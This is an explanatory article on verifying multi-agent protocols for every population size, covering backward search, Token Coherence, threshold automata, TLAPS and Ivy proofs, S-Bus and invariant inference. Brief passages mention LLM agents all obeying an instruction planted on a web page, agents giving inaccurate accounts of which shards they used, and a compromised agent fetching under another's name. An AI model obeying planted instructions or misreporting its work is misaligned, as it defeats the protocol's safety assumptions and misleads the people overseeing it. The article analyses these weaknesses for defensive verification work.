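| 2 | 2 | 2 or more | 1 or more |

A third round would need a balance of 3, which is impossible, so the search stops. Every row requires at least one agent that has paid, and at the start no agent has. Design C therefore never exceeds a cap of two units, however many agents there are. A different cap needs a new search because the balance is part of each configuration.

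The method requires that if a group of agents can take a step, any larger group containing it can take the same step and still contain the smaller group afterward. Adding agents must also never remove a violation. "At least three agents have paid" meets this second requirement, but "exactly three agents have paid" does not.

The search must then end, because it can't keep finding new minimal configurations forever. With two local states, suppose the list contains a configuration with 3 agents in one state and 5 in the other. Any new entry must have at most 2 agents in the first state or at most 4 in the second. These possible entries lie on eight lines, each with one count fixed, and once the search adds an entry on a line, only finitely many lower ones remain on it. The same argument works for more states. Researchers call systems with these properties well-structured transition systems.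 Esparza, Finkel and Mayr proved in 1999 that backward search always terminates for broadcast protocols, whereas a forward search over counts may not.

The guarantee does not include a practical time limit. According to *Keeping a Crowd Safe* (2014), the worst-case time for broadcast protocols grows faster than any primitive recursive function. *The Complexity of Nested Reset Counter Systems* (2026) extends the analysis to agents arranged in graphs or trees with a depth limit k. The problem remains decidable, but its complexity class depends on k and belongs to the same hierarchy of extremely fast-growing classes. Limiting the depth of delegation can therefore make a check possible but still too slow to be practical.

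Real protocols can be far easier to verify than the worst case. Delzanno used backward search to verify five cache coherence protocols for any number of caches. MESI, a standard protocol, took at most three rounds and about a second per property. For some of the others, the search was not guaranteed to terminate, because a cache had to test whether any other cache held a copy. One of his two tools failed to finish on two properties, but the other finished on every property, taking at most 84 seconds.

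Tests for an empty state complicate verification because an extra agent can make them fail. If a step requires that no other agent be busy, adding one busy agent blocks it. *The Power of Well-Structured Systems* (2014) explains that broadcast protocols with these tests can simulate any Turing machine. Delzanno weakened the tests to guarantee termination, but the weakened model produced errors that the original protocol didn't have. Jaber and colleagues instead compare only configurations that satisfy the same conditions. Their method works when any action that brings its initiators into a guarded set of states also brings all other agents there, as happens when all agents enter a new phase together.

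### Token Coherence for any number of agents

*Token Coherence* (Parakhin, 2026) adapts MESI to documents that AI agents share. Many orchestrators resend a changed document in full to every agent. In the paper's example, five agents working for 50 steps on an 8,192-token document use about two million tokens just to receive it (tokens are the units of text an LLM processes). Under Token Coherence, each agent keeps a copy and fetches a new one only after a change has made the old one invalid.

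A copy can be in one of four states. Modified means that the agent has changed the document, Exclusive that it may do so, Shared that it holds a valid copy for reading, and Invalid that it must fetch the document before using it. In the TLA+ model, all agents start in Shared and can take four actions:

| Action | Required state | New state of the agent | Effect on all other agents |
|---|---|---|---|
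| upgrade | Shared | Exclusive | become Invalid |
| write | Exclusive or Modified | Modified | become Invalid |
| fetch | Invalid | Shared | none |
| read | any except Invalid | unchanged | none |

Parakhin ran TLC with three agents and one document. He reports about 2,400 distinct states, no deadlock and no violation of three properties: at most one agent is in the Modified state, the version number never decreases, and copies are never more than a fixed amount out of date. He considers three agents sufficient but concedes that four or five might reveal further problems. He believes the properties also hold for ten agents because the specification is symmetric, but says he has not verified this.

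The published actions are enough to settle the single-writer property for every N. Parakhin's paper doesn't contain this derivation, which applies the backward search above to his table of actions. The smallest violation has two agents in Modified, and no action can create it:

- A write leaves exactly one agent in Modified, because everyone else becomes Invalid.
- An upgrade leaves none, because the upgrading agent becomes Exclusive and everyone else becomes Invalid.
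- Fetching and reading don't change the number of agents in Modified, so they reach a violation only from a state that already is one.

The search adds nothing in its first round and stops. No agent starts in Modified, so two agents can never both hold the modified copy, however many agents there are.

This property would also have been easy to check directly for ten agents. After the first upgrade, exactly one agent is Exclusive or Modified and the others are Shared or Invalid. Counting agents by state therefore gives only 2N + 1 reachable configurations, which is 7 for three agents and 21 for ten. Even when agents are tracked individually, three agents have just 25 reachable combinations of the four states. The rest of the roughly 2,400 states must come from version numbers and step counts, which do not affect who may write.

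Delzanno also treats a state as unsafe if one cache holds a modified copy while another holds a shared one. MESI rules this out for any number of caches, but the published Token Coherence actions allow it with two agents. If agent 1 upgrades and writes, and agent 2 then fetches, agent 2 is in Shared while agent 1 is still in Modified. In the hardware protocols Delzanno describes, the fetch would have moved both to Shared.

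The difference matters because, in Parakhin's description, the central copy stays out of date until the writer commits its changes. Agent 2 could therefore receive the old text marked as valid. TLC did not report this because the single-writer property compares only agents in the Modified state. The model also has no separate commit action and raises the version number when an agent writes, so it treats agent 2's copy as current.

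### When invalidations arrive late

In the deployed design, a central authority sends invalidations over an asynchronous event bus, so they can arrive after other agents have acted. Parakhin acknowledges that he has not formalised these intermediate states. A model can represent the delay by letting an upgrade or a write change only the agent that performs it, with each peer becoming Invalid in some later step.

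The first item in the derivation then fails. A write no longer leaves exactly one agent in Modified, because an earlier writer may not have received its invalidation. The backward search now finds a path to the start. Two agents in Modified can come from one in Modified and one in Exclusive, which can come from two in Exclusive, then one in Exclusive and one in Shared, and finally two in Shared. Read forwards, this is a violation in four steps:

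1. Agent 1 upgrades.
2. Agent 2, which has not yet received the invalidation, also upgrades.
3. Agent 1 writes.
4. Agent 2 writes.

The other agents can stay idle, so the violation is possible for every N ≥ 2. It requires both upgrade and write invalidations to be late. If upgrades still invalidate all peers atomically, a second agent can't be Exclusive or Modified at the same time as the first. If writes still invalidate all peers atomically, a second write always removes the first writer from Modified.

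Parakhin gives the same four-step run as a counterexample for a model in which he removed the invalidation from upgrades. With the write action as printed, however, step 3 makes agent 2 Invalid and prevents step 4, so the model he ran must have differed from the published one.

A lock at the authority would prevent the second upgrade, however late the invalidations arrive. The paper describes such a lock, with a default limit of 30 seconds, but the TLA+ model leaves it out. But if an agent holds the lock past the limit, the authority can give it to another agent while the first still acts as if it holds the lock. Parakhin observed timers expiring during legitimate writes when LLM responses took more than 20 seconds.

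The software has since gained a check against this. According to the PyPI page for *agent-coherence*, taking back a lock now increases a counter, and the coordinator rejects any commit carrying the old value. TLC checks five specifications after every code change, and each specification has a deliberately broken version that must fail. The guarantees apply only to agents that write through a single coordinator on one machine. One release also fixed a fault in file-handling code that silently lost updates. The model didn't cover that code, so the checked protocol property still held despite the fault.

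### How stale a copy can get

The four counts don't contain enough information to check the staleness property, because two agents in Shared may hold different versions and the count of Shared agents doesn't distinguish them.

With atomic invalidation, the published actions make this information unnecessary. A write invalidates every other copy and a fetch always returns the latest version, so in the model, every copy that isn't Invalid has the latest version number, for any number of agents.

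The published formula for bounded staleness can be violated even when the document hasn't changed. It subtracts the version number at an agent's last synchronisation from the number of steps the agent has taken, and requires the result to be at most 3. Each read adds a step, and no action resets the step count, so an agent that starts with version 1 and reads five times reaches 5 − 1 = 4. TLC would find this violation with one agent unless a bound on the model stopped each agent after four reads. The version number and the step count can grow without limit, so a finite search must have used some bound, but the published specification doesn't include one.

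A better measure would be a copy's age, meaning the number of writes since its agent last synchronised. To check whether any agent reads a copy more than three writes old, an engineer needs only five values for the age: 0, 1, 2, 3 and "more than 3". Each agent therefore still has a finite number of local states when the age is added to them. A write raises the age of every other copy by one, which is still a broadcast, so backward search applies again.

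If invalidations can arrive late, this search would find a violation with two agents. One agent writes four times, and the other then reads its old copy before the first invalidation arrives. Parakhin assumes that the event bus eventually delivers every invalidation, but this doesn't limit how many writes can come first, so the protocol needs another rule. Making the writer wait until no peer has an invalidation outstanding would work, but this is a test for an empty state, which removes the guarantee that the search terminates. Requiring each agent to contact the authority before every read would also work, without such a test, but it loses much of the saving from local copies.

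An engineer can't always reduce an agent's data to a few values in this way. *Parameterized Verification of Coverability in Well-Structured Broadcast Networks* (Balasubramanian, 2018) covers agents that may have infinitely many local states, provided each agent is itself a well-structured system. An algorithm can still decide whether a bad state is reachable if the links between agents can change during a run, or if they form one of several kinds of fixed network.

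### Quorums and faulty agents

Some protocols let a decision take effect only when a quorum, a required number of agents, supports it. They are often meant to work even if some agents are faulty. Let f be the number of faulty agents in a run and t the largest number the protocol should tolerate. An agent with a Byzantine fault can do anything, including telling different agents different things, so Byzantine faults also cover an AI agent under an attacker's control. Pease, Shostak and Lamport proved that agreement among N agents is possible under Byzantine faults exactly when N > 3t and f ≤ t (cited in *A Short Counterexample Property for Safety and Liveness Verification*, 2016).

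The smallest population that tolerates one fault is therefore N = 4, and the smallest that tolerates two is N = 7. Successfully checking a protocol at N = 4 doesn't show that it works at N = 7. Suppose agents vote on a payment, and each agent accepts whichever decision it sees more than half of all agents support. Correct agents vote once, while faulty agents can vote both ways.

With N = 4 and one faulty agent, a decision needs three votes. The faulty agent can add one vote to each side, so two conflicting decisions would need two correct votes each. Only three agents are correct, so the check passes. With N = 7 and two faulty agents, a decision needs four votes. If three correct agents approve the payment and two reject it, the faulty agents can vote for both sides and bring the totals to five and four. Some agents then accept the payment while others reject it.

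Checking N = 5 with one fault would have exposed the problem, but the protocol passes with N = 6 and one fault. Backward search over ordinary counts doesn't work for this protocol, because the required number of votes rises with N and extra agents can block a step.

A threshold automaton, a model designed for such protocols, describes one correct agent as a finite set of local states and the steps between them. Shared counters record how many messages of each kind the correct agents have sent. A step can require a counter to reach a threshold, a linear expression in N, t and f. The engineer also states a resilience condition, such as N > 3t and t ≥ f, that limits the values the check has to consider.

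The model represents Byzantine agents collectively, by the extra votes they can send. *Modular Parameterized Model Checking of Threshold-Based Distributed Algorithms* (2026) explains that a correct agent may see up to f extra votes for any value, so a rule that waits for N − t votes becomes a condition that correct agents have sent at least N − t − f. For agents that follow the rules until they crash, *Complexity of Verification and Synthesis of Threshold Automata* (2020) calls for a copy of the automaton for every agent, faulty or not.

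The voting example shows how this covers all populations. Let a and r be the numbers of correct agents that approve and reject, and let q be the number of votes a decision needs. Conflicting decisions require

a + f ≥ q, r + f ≥ q and a + r ≤ N − f.

Together these give 2q ≤ N + f. With N = 7, f = 2 and q = 4, the condition is 8 ≤ 9, so a conflict is possible. If the protocol instead requires q = N − t votes, a conflict is possible only if N ≤ 2t + f ≤ 3t. This contradicts N > 3t, so the corrected rule is safe for every permitted N, t and f.

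Protocols with several rounds of messages need a computer for this reasoning. In the standard model, the shared counters never decrease, so each threshold can change from unmet to met only once. A tool can therefore divide every run into a limited number of stretches between these changes. Within a stretch, it can treat many agents taking the same step as one combined step by an unknown number of agents. *A Short Counterexample Property for Safety and Liveness Verification* uses this structure to bound the length of the counterexamples a tool must consider, and the bound does not depend on N. The tool then passes the resulting conditions to an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a logical formula that may include arithmetic.

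*Counter Attack on Byzantine Generals* (2012) introduced parameterised model checking with threshold conditions and a resilience condition, using an earlier abstraction technique. The related paper *Starting a Dialog between Model Checking and Fault-tolerant Distributed Algorithms* (2012) first checked four algorithms at fixed sizes to test whether its models were appropriate, then verified all four for every combination of parameters that the resilience condition allows.

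The resilience condition is an assumption about the deployed system, and verification doesn't establish it. Seven agents that run the same LLM and read the same web page may all follow the same planted instruction. In that case f could be seven, and a proof for f ≤ 2 would not apply.

### Swarms and agents in arrays

Felli, Gianola and Montali (2020), in *SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems*, store each agent variable in an array with one entry per agent and no fixed length, which avoids both cutoffs and explicit counts. They express a violation as a formula, such as "two different agents i and j are both in the restricted area". Their tool searches backwards from this formula and uses an SMT solver to recognise when a new formula adds no new states.

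One example is a swarm of robots attacking a position defended by a cannon. A robot has to pass through waypoint A or B. The cannon can block one waypoint with an electromagnetic pulse and fire at robots in the other, and snow may make some paths impassable. The number of attacking robots is unknown. If every shot destroys all the robots at a waypoint, the cannon can block A and clear B whenever robots arrive. If a shot is certain to destroy only one robot, two robots that reach B together have a chance of getting through, which a check with one attacker would miss.

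Counter abstraction fits this swarm too. It tracks only how many robots are at the start, at A, at B, at the target or destroyed, and the state of the cannon and the snow. This works because the robots are interchangeable, have a finite set of positions and don't remember one another. A swarm in which each robot follows a particular neighbour would not meet these conditions.

The array method also assumes a finite number of agent types, each with finitely many local states, and a single environment such as the cannon. An agent's action may depend on whether some agent is in a given state, but not on whether all agents are. The method checks only safety properties. Felli and colleagues prove that any answer it gives is correct, and that the search always ends if the conditions for actions and the property meet a restriction on their form called locality. Unlike Kouvaros and Lomuscio's method,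 the array method doesn't require first showing that the environment can match every move of a single agent.

The engineer also has to choose which agents take part in a joint action. In one version of the model, every agent that can join must do so, as when a shot hits everyone. In the other, at least one agent joins. Neither version suits design C, because two agents could join the same payment while the service deducts it only once. Felli and colleagues' framework can also restrict a joint action to the environment and a single agent, as a payment requires.

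## Proof for any number of agents

An engineer can also prove a protocol correct for every N directly, using an inductive invariant. Such a proof can handle sums, unbounded counters and agents that know one another's names, which most of the methods above cannot handle.

### The three obligations

Write Inv for the proposed invariant and P for the safety property. The definition of an inductive invariant gives the proof three obligations:

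1. Inv is true in every initial state.
2. If Inv is true in a state, it is still true after any permitted step.
3. Whenever Inv is true, P is true.

Inv is true at the start and every step preserves it, so Inv is true throughout every run, and so is P. The proof doesn't require listing the reachable states, and it covers any number of agents because obligation 2 doesn't limit the size of the group.

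The earlier argument that design C stays within its cap has this form. Let b be the shared balance, T the total spending and C the cap. Then P is T ≤ C, and Inv is the condition that b + T = C and b ≥ 0.

1. At the start b = C and T = 0, so b + T = C, and b is not negative.
2. Suppose Inv is true and some agent pays a. The balance falls by a and total spending rises by a, so b + T doesn't change. The agent could pay only if a ≤ b, so the new balance is not negative.
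3. If b + T = C and b ≥ 0, then T = C − b ≤ C.

This argument covers every N and C, whereas the backward search in the previous section needed a new run for each cap. It never uses the individual limits, so the group stays within the cap even if somebody sets those limits incorrectly.

A new agent can join during a run, because it has spent nothing and leaves T unchanged. If an agent leaves and the model resets its sᵢ to 0 for the next occupant, T falls and obligation 2 fails. The engineer would then have to add a variable for money spent by agents that have left.

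The proof also assumes a single payment service, so it doesn't cover the faulty version with two services described earlier.

### When an obligation fails

P by itself does not satisfy obligation 2. Take design C with two agents, a cap of 1 and an individual limit of 1, in a state where agent 1 has spent 1 but the balance is still 1. Total spending is 1, so P is true. Agent 2 can now pay 1, because the balance covers it, and the total becomes 2, which exceeds the cap.

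Design C never reaches this state, since agent 1's payment would have reduced the balance to 0. But P doesn't include the balance, so a proof that assumes only P has to consider this state. Assuming b + T = C as well rules it out.

In *Paxos Made EPR*, Padon, Losa and colleagues (2017) call such a step a counterexample to induction. It leads from a state that satisfies the proposed invariant to one that doesn't. The invariant may be too weak, as P is here, or the protocol may be faulty.

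Design B is faulty, and the stronger invariant fails for it too. In the run shown earlier, the invariant is still true just before agent 2 pays from its outdated copy, and false afterwards. Design B can reach that point, so no stronger invariant will make the proof work.

TLC can look for counterexamples to induction if the engineer starts it from every state that satisfies the proposed invariant, instead of from the protocol's real initial states. For design C with two agents and both constants at 1, six combinations of balance and spending satisfy P, and two of them have a step that breaks it. Only three combinations satisfy the stronger invariant, and none of them has a step that breaks it. In *TLA+ Proofs*, Cousineau, Doligez and colleagues (2012) recommend running this test before attempting a proof. They warn that for most real protocols TLC can run it only on a model too small to give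 much confidence, although it still often finds simple mistakes.

### How TLAPS divides a proof

In TLAPS, the proof system for TLA+, the engineer writes the proof as a hierarchy of claims in the same language as the specification. A program called the proof manager turns the lowest-level claims into separate obligations and sends each one to automatic provers.

Cousineau and colleagues demonstrate this on Peterson's algorithm, which keeps two processes from entering a critical section at the same time. At the top level, their proof has the three obligations above and a final step that combines them. TLAPS proved obligations 1 and 3 once they specified which definitions to expand. Obligation 2 became a 65-line formula that the default provers, Zenon and Isabelle, failed to prove, but an SMT solver proved it in a few seconds.

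For larger protocols, an SMT solver can't prove all of obligation 2 at once either, so the engineer splits it. One claim may cover the variables' types and another the rest of the invariant, and each may then be split into one case per kind of step. The engineer keeps splitting until every piece is simple enough for some prover. *Towards Language Model Guided TLA+ Proof Automation* (2025), which describes a system that generates such proofs with an LLM, lists Z3 (an SMT solver), Zenon and Isabelle among the provers that TLAPS uses.

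The final step of the proof needs a little temporal logic to get from "every step preserves Inv" to "Inv is always true". TLAPS could not check this inference in 2012. By the time of *Simpler Specifications and Easier Proofs of Distributed Algorithms Using History Variables* (2018), TLAPS passed it to a temporal logic prover.

For Design C, the engineer would also have to define a sum over a set of agents, which TLA+ does not have built in, and prove that raising one agent's spending by *a* raises the sum by *a*. Chaudhuri, Doligez and colleagues (2010), in *Verifying Safety Properties With the TLA+ Proof System*, expect most users to assume such facts at first, but they consider unchecked assumptions a likely source of errors and advise testing them with TLC. They also think a wrong or incomplete specification is far more likely to cause trouble than a wrong proof that TLAPS accepts.

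Machine-checked proofs are long compared with the algorithms they verify. Chaudhuri and colleagues needed about 130 lines to prove the two-process version of Peterson's algorithm, which is a dozen lines long. Their proof of the Bakery algorithm, which also enforces mutual exclusion, covers any number of processes and takes 800 lines.

### How Ivy keeps each obligation decidable

When a prover fails on a TLAPS obligation, the engineer may not know whether the claim is false or just too hard for the prover. Ivy, another language and tool for protocol proofs, avoids this by restricting what the engineer can write. *Interactive Safety Verification of Distributed Protocols by Inductive Proof Decomposition* (2024) explains that Ivy's designers wanted every obligation to fall in a decidable part of logic, so that a failed check yields a concrete counterexample.

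The restricted logic is effectively propositional logic, or EPR. In its basic form, a formula contains no functions, and every "there exists" comes before every "for all". These restrictions limit how many agents a counterexample needs. Suppose an agent may take a lock only if nobody holds it, and the proposed invariant is that no two agents hold it at once. A counterexample to induction needs two agents that both hold the lock after the step, and the agent that took the step. The formula's other conditions, such as "nobody held the lock before", are about all agents, so they remain true if we delete the rest. Any counterexample with a thousand agents therefore contains one with at most three.

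A solver can settle obligation 2 for every N by considering groups of up to three agents. It examines single steps from every state that satisfies the invariant, including states no run can reach, whereas TLC normally follows runs from the initial states.

The guarantee no longer holds if the model requires, for example, that every agent have another agent as its supervisor. Each supervisor then needs a supervisor, so the solver may keep adding agents indefinitely. Padon and colleagues allow "for every x there is a y" when x and y are different kinds of object and the dependencies don't form a cycle. A rule that every agent has a home server is allowed as long as no other rule leads back from servers to agents.

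EPR also excludes ordinary arithmetic and counting. Padon and colleagues replace numbers with objects in a fixed order. They replace majorities with objects that represent sets of servers, and add an axiom that any two majorities share a member. These axioms hold for actual numbers and majorities, so a proof that uses them also applies to the actual protocol. They used this method to verify Paxos, a protocol by which servers agree on a single value, and five of its variants.

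EPR can't express the sum in design C. An engineer could instead represent each unit of the budget as an object that starts unspent, and have each one-unit payment mark an unspent object with the payer's name. The invariant would be that no object carries two names, which EPR can express. The engineer would then infer, outside the logic, that C objects with at most one name each amount to at most C units of spending.

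*A case study on parametric verification of failure detectors* (2021) reports that its researchers needed about four weeks to learn Ivy from scratch and prove the invariants, although the specifications fell outside Ivy's decidable logic. A failure detector tells the members of a group which others seem to have crashed. The open parameters were two timing bounds instead of the number of agents. The researchers had already found invariants for fixed values of those bounds, so the four weeks exclude part of the search for an invariant. They also don't cover any liveness properties.

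### Both methods on one agent protocol

*S-Bus* (Khan, 2026) applies both model checking and proof to a protocol for LLM agents. S-Bus is a server that holds text the agents share. The text is divided into named pieces called shards, and each write to a shard raises its version number by one. Agents fetch and commit text through ordinary web requests. Each agent is meant to write only to its own shard and read the others.

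Suppose one agent is writing a database migration and another is writing tests. Both fetch version 3 of a shared schema, which is for the database PostgreSQL. A third agent then changes the schema to SQLite, creating version 4. Without a check, the first two would commit work for the wrong database. S-Bus logs which version of each shard an agent has fetched, so it can detect the problem when the agent commits:

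1. The server compares every other shard in the agent's log with that shard's current version, and rejects the commit if any version differs.
2. It also rejects the commit if the agent's own shard isn't at the version the agent expected.
3. Otherwise it writes the new text and raises the version number.

After a rejection, the agent fetches the changed shard and revises its work. In one experiment, four agents planned the parts of a data pipeline. With the check switched off, 590 of 639 commits relied on an outdated version of another agent's part, compared with none of 638 when it was on.

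| Check | Agents | Other limits | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLC | 3 | 3 shards | 20,763,484 states | no violation |
| TLC | 4 | 3 shards; versions and retries limited to 2 | 2,811,301 states | no violation |
| TLAPS | any number | one unproved axiom | 687 obligations | two theorems |
| TLC, replicated version | 2 | 3 servers, 2 shards, versions up to 3 | 247,249 states | no violation of the model's safety invariant |

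The search with four agents covered less than a seventh as many states as the search with three, because Khan lowered the limits on versions and retries. The software's default is five retries. A complete four-agent search with versions up to 3 has not yet been done, so neither search could have found a fault that needs four agents and a third version.

TLAPS had no such limits, but it worked on a different TLA+ module from the one TLC searched, so both TLC runs could have missed a mistake in the module used for the proof.

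### What the two theorems add

Khan's first theorem, ReadSetSoundness, is that no agent's log contains a version newer than the current one. This is an inductive invariant because the logs start empty, a fetch records the current version, and a commit can only raise version numbers. However, it is too weak to rule out the fault that S-Bus is meant to prevent. The agent with the outdated schema has version 3 in its log while the current version is 4, which the theorem allows. Khan therefore describes the theorem as a necessary condition for the full property.

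The commit theorem, ORICommitSafety, is meant to capture that full property. It states that a commit happens only when every other shard in the agent's log is still at the logged version. The server already tests this condition before it accepts a commit, so the theorem is trivially true for any number of agents and adds nothing to that test. Fernandez's invariant about approved risk scores had the same weakness. The theorem could still be a useful safeguard against later edits, since the proof would fail if somebody removed the test or added another way to commit.

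Users need a slightly different guarantee, that nobody changed the other shards between the fetch and the commit. This follows from the guard because every write raises a shard's version and nothing lowers it, so if the version is the same at the commit as at the fetch, no write happened in between. An earlier TLAPS proof by Khan, with 103 obligations, established that versions never decrease. The guarantee therefore holds in the model for every N. The argument takes only a few lines, and the 687 obligations reflect how finely TLAPS had to divide it.

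Neither theorem is about liveness. When Khan had all agents write to one shard, which is not the intended use, the share of attempts that met a conflict rose from 65% with four agents to 85.6% with 16. If attempts are independent, the chance of succeeding within five falls from about 88% to 54%. (Khan prints 47% for 16 agents, but the formula in the paper gives 54%.)

### The axiom behind the proof

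Both theorems depend on an axiom that Khan could not derive in TLAPS. Khan first states in words that a function with domain S and values in T belongs to [S → T], the set of all functions from S to T. This is true, but the formula printed later in the paper omits the premise that f is a function. It states only that if DOMAIN f = S and f[x] ∈ T for every x in S, then f ∈ [S → T].

This makes a difference in TLA+ because the language has no types. In many languages only a function can have a domain, but in TLA+ DOMAIN 5 is a legal expression with an unspecified value. The corresponding law in Merz and Vanzetto (2015), *Encoding TLA+ set theory into many-sorted first-order logic*, therefore includes a separate condition that f is a function.

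Without that condition, the axiom implies that every value in TLA+ is a function. For any value f, let S be DOMAIN f and let T be the set of all f[x] with x in S. Both premises are then true by definition, so f belongs to [S → T]. The number 5, for example, would be a function, which the usual rules of TLA+ don't imply. This may be why Khan's attempts to derive the axiom failed.

The repair looks easy. The axiom follows from Merz and Vanzetto's law once the missing premise is restored. Khan would then have to prove that the logs and the table of shards are functions, which should be simple if the specification builds them with TLA+'s function notation. The flaw probably doesn't affect either theorem, but it is the kind of mistake behind Chaudhuri and colleagues' warning about "obviously true" assumptions.

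### What the proof leaves out

The proof is about a TLA+ model that has no formal connection to the server's Rust code. Khan also proved nine lemmas in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, but these are about a second description of the algorithm, not the Rust code. The evidence for the code comes from tests. Under heavy contention, S-Bus and two database systems together rejected 427,308 conflicting commits and accepted no corrupt ones.

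The printed algorithm already differs from the model in one detail. The server collects the agent's log entries just before it takes the lock that makes the commit atomic. If the same agent fetches another shard between these two steps, the new entry is in the log but the server doesn't check it. This may be harmless, because the agent had already sent its text, but the commit theorem doesn't cover this case.

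S-Bus can also run on three servers that use Raft. The leader answers a fetch before it has copied the log entry to the other servers, which takes about 5 milliseconds. If it fails before the copying finishes, its successor has no record of the fetch and may accept a commit based on outdated text. TLC found no violation of the safety invariant in a model of this version, yet a separate check confirmed that the model can reach a commit that nobody has validated. Both results can be right only if the invariant permits such commits. In 30 tests, the new leader always rejected the outdated commit, but Khan stopped the old leader only after it had had time to copy the log entry. Khan estimates that a full proof of the replicated version would take 6 to 12 person-months.

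The proof also doesn't cover malicious agents. Khan assumes that agents don't forge version numbers or lists of what they have read. An agent gives its own name in each fetch request, and the server doesn't yet authenticate that name, so an attacker who controls an agent could fetch a shard under another name and leave no trace in that agent's log. Khan plans to add signed requests.

### Reads the server cannot observe

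Even honest agents use text without fetching it in the same step, because an LLM can work from what is already in its conversation. Khan measured this on programming tasks, with four agents working for 20 steps each. Khan counted a read each time an agent's output named a shard, then checked whether the agent had fetched that shard in the same step. Of 128,622 reads, 95,022 (73.9%) had no matching fetch. The share ranged from 51% to 84% across task types. The count includes only exact names, so it misses shards that an agent used without naming.

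Many of these reads are less dangerous than the figure suggests. If an agent fetches a shard at step 5 and uses it from memory at step 12, the entry from step 5 is still in its log, and the server compares that entry with the shard's current version when the agent commits. In a later experiment on the same workload, the logs contained 99.8% of the shards that agents reported using.

Those reports are unreliable. In a separate experiment, LLM judges found that agents had not needed 32% of the shards they claimed to have used, and a human annotator put the share at 49%. These false claims don't support Khan's conclusion that the logs cover less than 70% of genuine reads. If the logs lack only 0.2% of the claimed shards, removing false claims can't increase that gap to 30%. Coverage would be much lower only if agents also used many shards they didn't report, which Khan acknowledges is possible.

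A log entry shows that the server delivered a text, but not that the agent used it. Khan tested a program that watched for shard names in an agent's output and fetched the latest version of each shard for the agent. This brought the log up to date, so the server accepted the commit, but the LLM had written its text from the old version. The final text was corrupt in all 20 trials, the same result as with the check switched off.

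## Finding the invariants a general proof needs

Khan's first theorem was already an inductive invariant, so its proof didn't need a stronger condition. Most safety properties aren't inductive, and the hardest part of a general proof tends to be finding a stronger condition that is. A small instance can help because its reachable states often show a pattern that holds for every N.

### Guessing an invariant from three agents

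Pnueli, Ruah and Zuck (2001), in *Automatic Deductive Verification with Invisible Invariants*, turned this into an automatic method. One of their examples is a lock. Each agent is idle, waiting, editing or finishing. A waiting agent can start editing only if the lock is free, and a finishing agent frees the lock as it goes idle. The property P is that two agents never edit at once. The method has five steps:

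1. Compute all the reachable states of a small instance.
2. Keep only what these states reveal about the shared variables and one or two of the agents.
3. Turn the result into a statement about every agent, or every pair of agents. This is the candidate invariant.
4. Check on small instances that the candidate is true at the start and that every step preserves it.
5. Check that the candidate implies P.

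With two agents, step 1 shows that both are idle or waiting when the lock is free, and that exactly one is editing or finishing when the lock is held. If step 2 keeps only agent 1, the candidate becomes "when the lock is free, every agent is idle or waiting".

This candidate fails step 4. It allows a state in which the lock isn't free, agent 1 is editing and agent 2 is finishing. If agent 2 then frees the lock, agent 1 is still editing while the lock is free. The protocol never reaches such a state, but step 2 removed the information that rules it out.

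Keeping two agents out of three preserves that information. The new candidate is "if one agent is editing or finishing, the lock isn't free and every other agent is idle or waiting". It passes steps 4 and 5. The program does all this without showing anyone the candidate, which is why Pnueli and colleagues call the invariants invisible.

### When a finite check is a proof

Steps 1 to 3 produce only a candidate invariant, since three agents may not show everything that a thousand can do. Step 4 proves that the candidate is inductive for every N, although in the lock example it examines at most three agents.

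The reason is a small-model theorem, which rests on the same kind of argument as Ivy's decidable obligations. If a step breaks the candidate invariant about pairs of agents, the failure can be reproduced with only the agent that took the step and the two agents that now violate the invariant.

A shared variable that names an agent, such as the current client of a server, can add two more agents to the failure, the one it names before the step and the one it names after. With b such variables, Pnueli and colleagues need to check at most 2b + 2 agents for a candidate about single agents and 2b + 3 for one about pairs. The bounds fall to b + 2 and b + 3 if every step sets these variables to agents that the old state or the step already identifies.

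P can hold at these sizes and still fail at larger ones, so they aren't cutoffs for P. For example, let P be the property that the coordinator and a worker are never in their last phases together. The two-cycle protocol described earlier first violates P with 16 agents, so a search with three finds nothing wrong. The candidate that the method derives from the three-agent states implies P, so it can't be inductive for every N. By the theorem, it must fail step 4 with three agents or fewer. The method therefore can't wrongly verify this protocol, although an engineer who only ran TLC with three agents could mistake it for a correct one.

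The method also worked on a cache protocol by Steve German, in which a central controller grants any number of clients shared or exclusive access to data. The property to prove was that no client has shared access while another has exclusive access. A candidate invariant about single clients failed, but one about pairs of clients succeeded. Using an instance with four clients, it took about 15 seconds to compute and three minutes to check. Adding a variable that recorded the last client to receive access made a single-client candidate work too, and cut the total time to about 33 seconds. For two deliberately faulty versions of the protocol, the method found inductive candidates about pairs, but they didn't imply the property.

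A failed attempt doesn't show that the protocol is wrong, because the guess may have been poor. Like the cutoff theorems, the theorem also requires that each agent have a fixed, finite set of states and that agents not store one another's names. It usually doesn't cover liveness properties, so *Liveness with Invisible Ranking* (Fang, Piterman and colleagues, 2004) develops separate proof rules for them.

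### Generalising one clause at a time

*On Symmetry and Quantification* (Goel and Sakallah, 2021) presents IC3PO, a tool that builds the invariant from smaller pieces. IC3PO starts with P and looks for counterexamples to induction in a small instance. When it shows that the protocol can't reach such a state within the number of steps considered so far, it adds a clause, a short condition that excludes the state and often others like it.

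Each clause names particular agents. If the agents are interchangeable, the same clause must hold after any renaming, and IC3PO uses the pattern of names to express all the renamed versions as one general statement. With three agents, it would generalise as follows:

| Clause about agents 1, 2 and 3 | General statement |
|---|---|
| agents 1 and 2 are not both editing | no two agents are both editing |
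| agent 1, 2 or 3 is idle | some agent is idle |
| if agent 1 is editing, agent 2 or 3 is reviewing | if an agent is editing, some other agent is reviewing |

The size of the instance affects which general statement the rule produces. With only two agents, "agents 1 and 2 are not both editing" mentions every agent in the same way, so the rule turns it into "some agent is not editing". The two statements are equivalent for two agents, but the second is much weaker for three.

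To catch such mistakes, IC3PO enlarges the instance by one agent, then by one object of each other kind, and tests whether the invariant is still inductive. If it isn't, the tool repeats the search in a larger instance. Goel and Sakallah believe that passing these tests guarantees the invariant for all sizes, but they have no proof of this. IC3PO then uses a solver to check the invariant with no limit on the number of agents. Only this last check can prove the invariant, and for some protocols it falls outside decidable logic, so the solver may never finish.

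One example is a voting protocol in which a value wins once every member of some quorum has voted for it. Here P is the property that two different values never win. From an instance with three nodes, three quorums and three values, IC3PO derived two supporting conditions: no node votes for two values, and every winning value has a quorum whose members all voted for it. These conditions were still inductive with a fourth node and with a fourth value, and then passed the unlimited check. The search took 192 solver queries, compared with 7,814 for an earlier tool that did not use symmetry.

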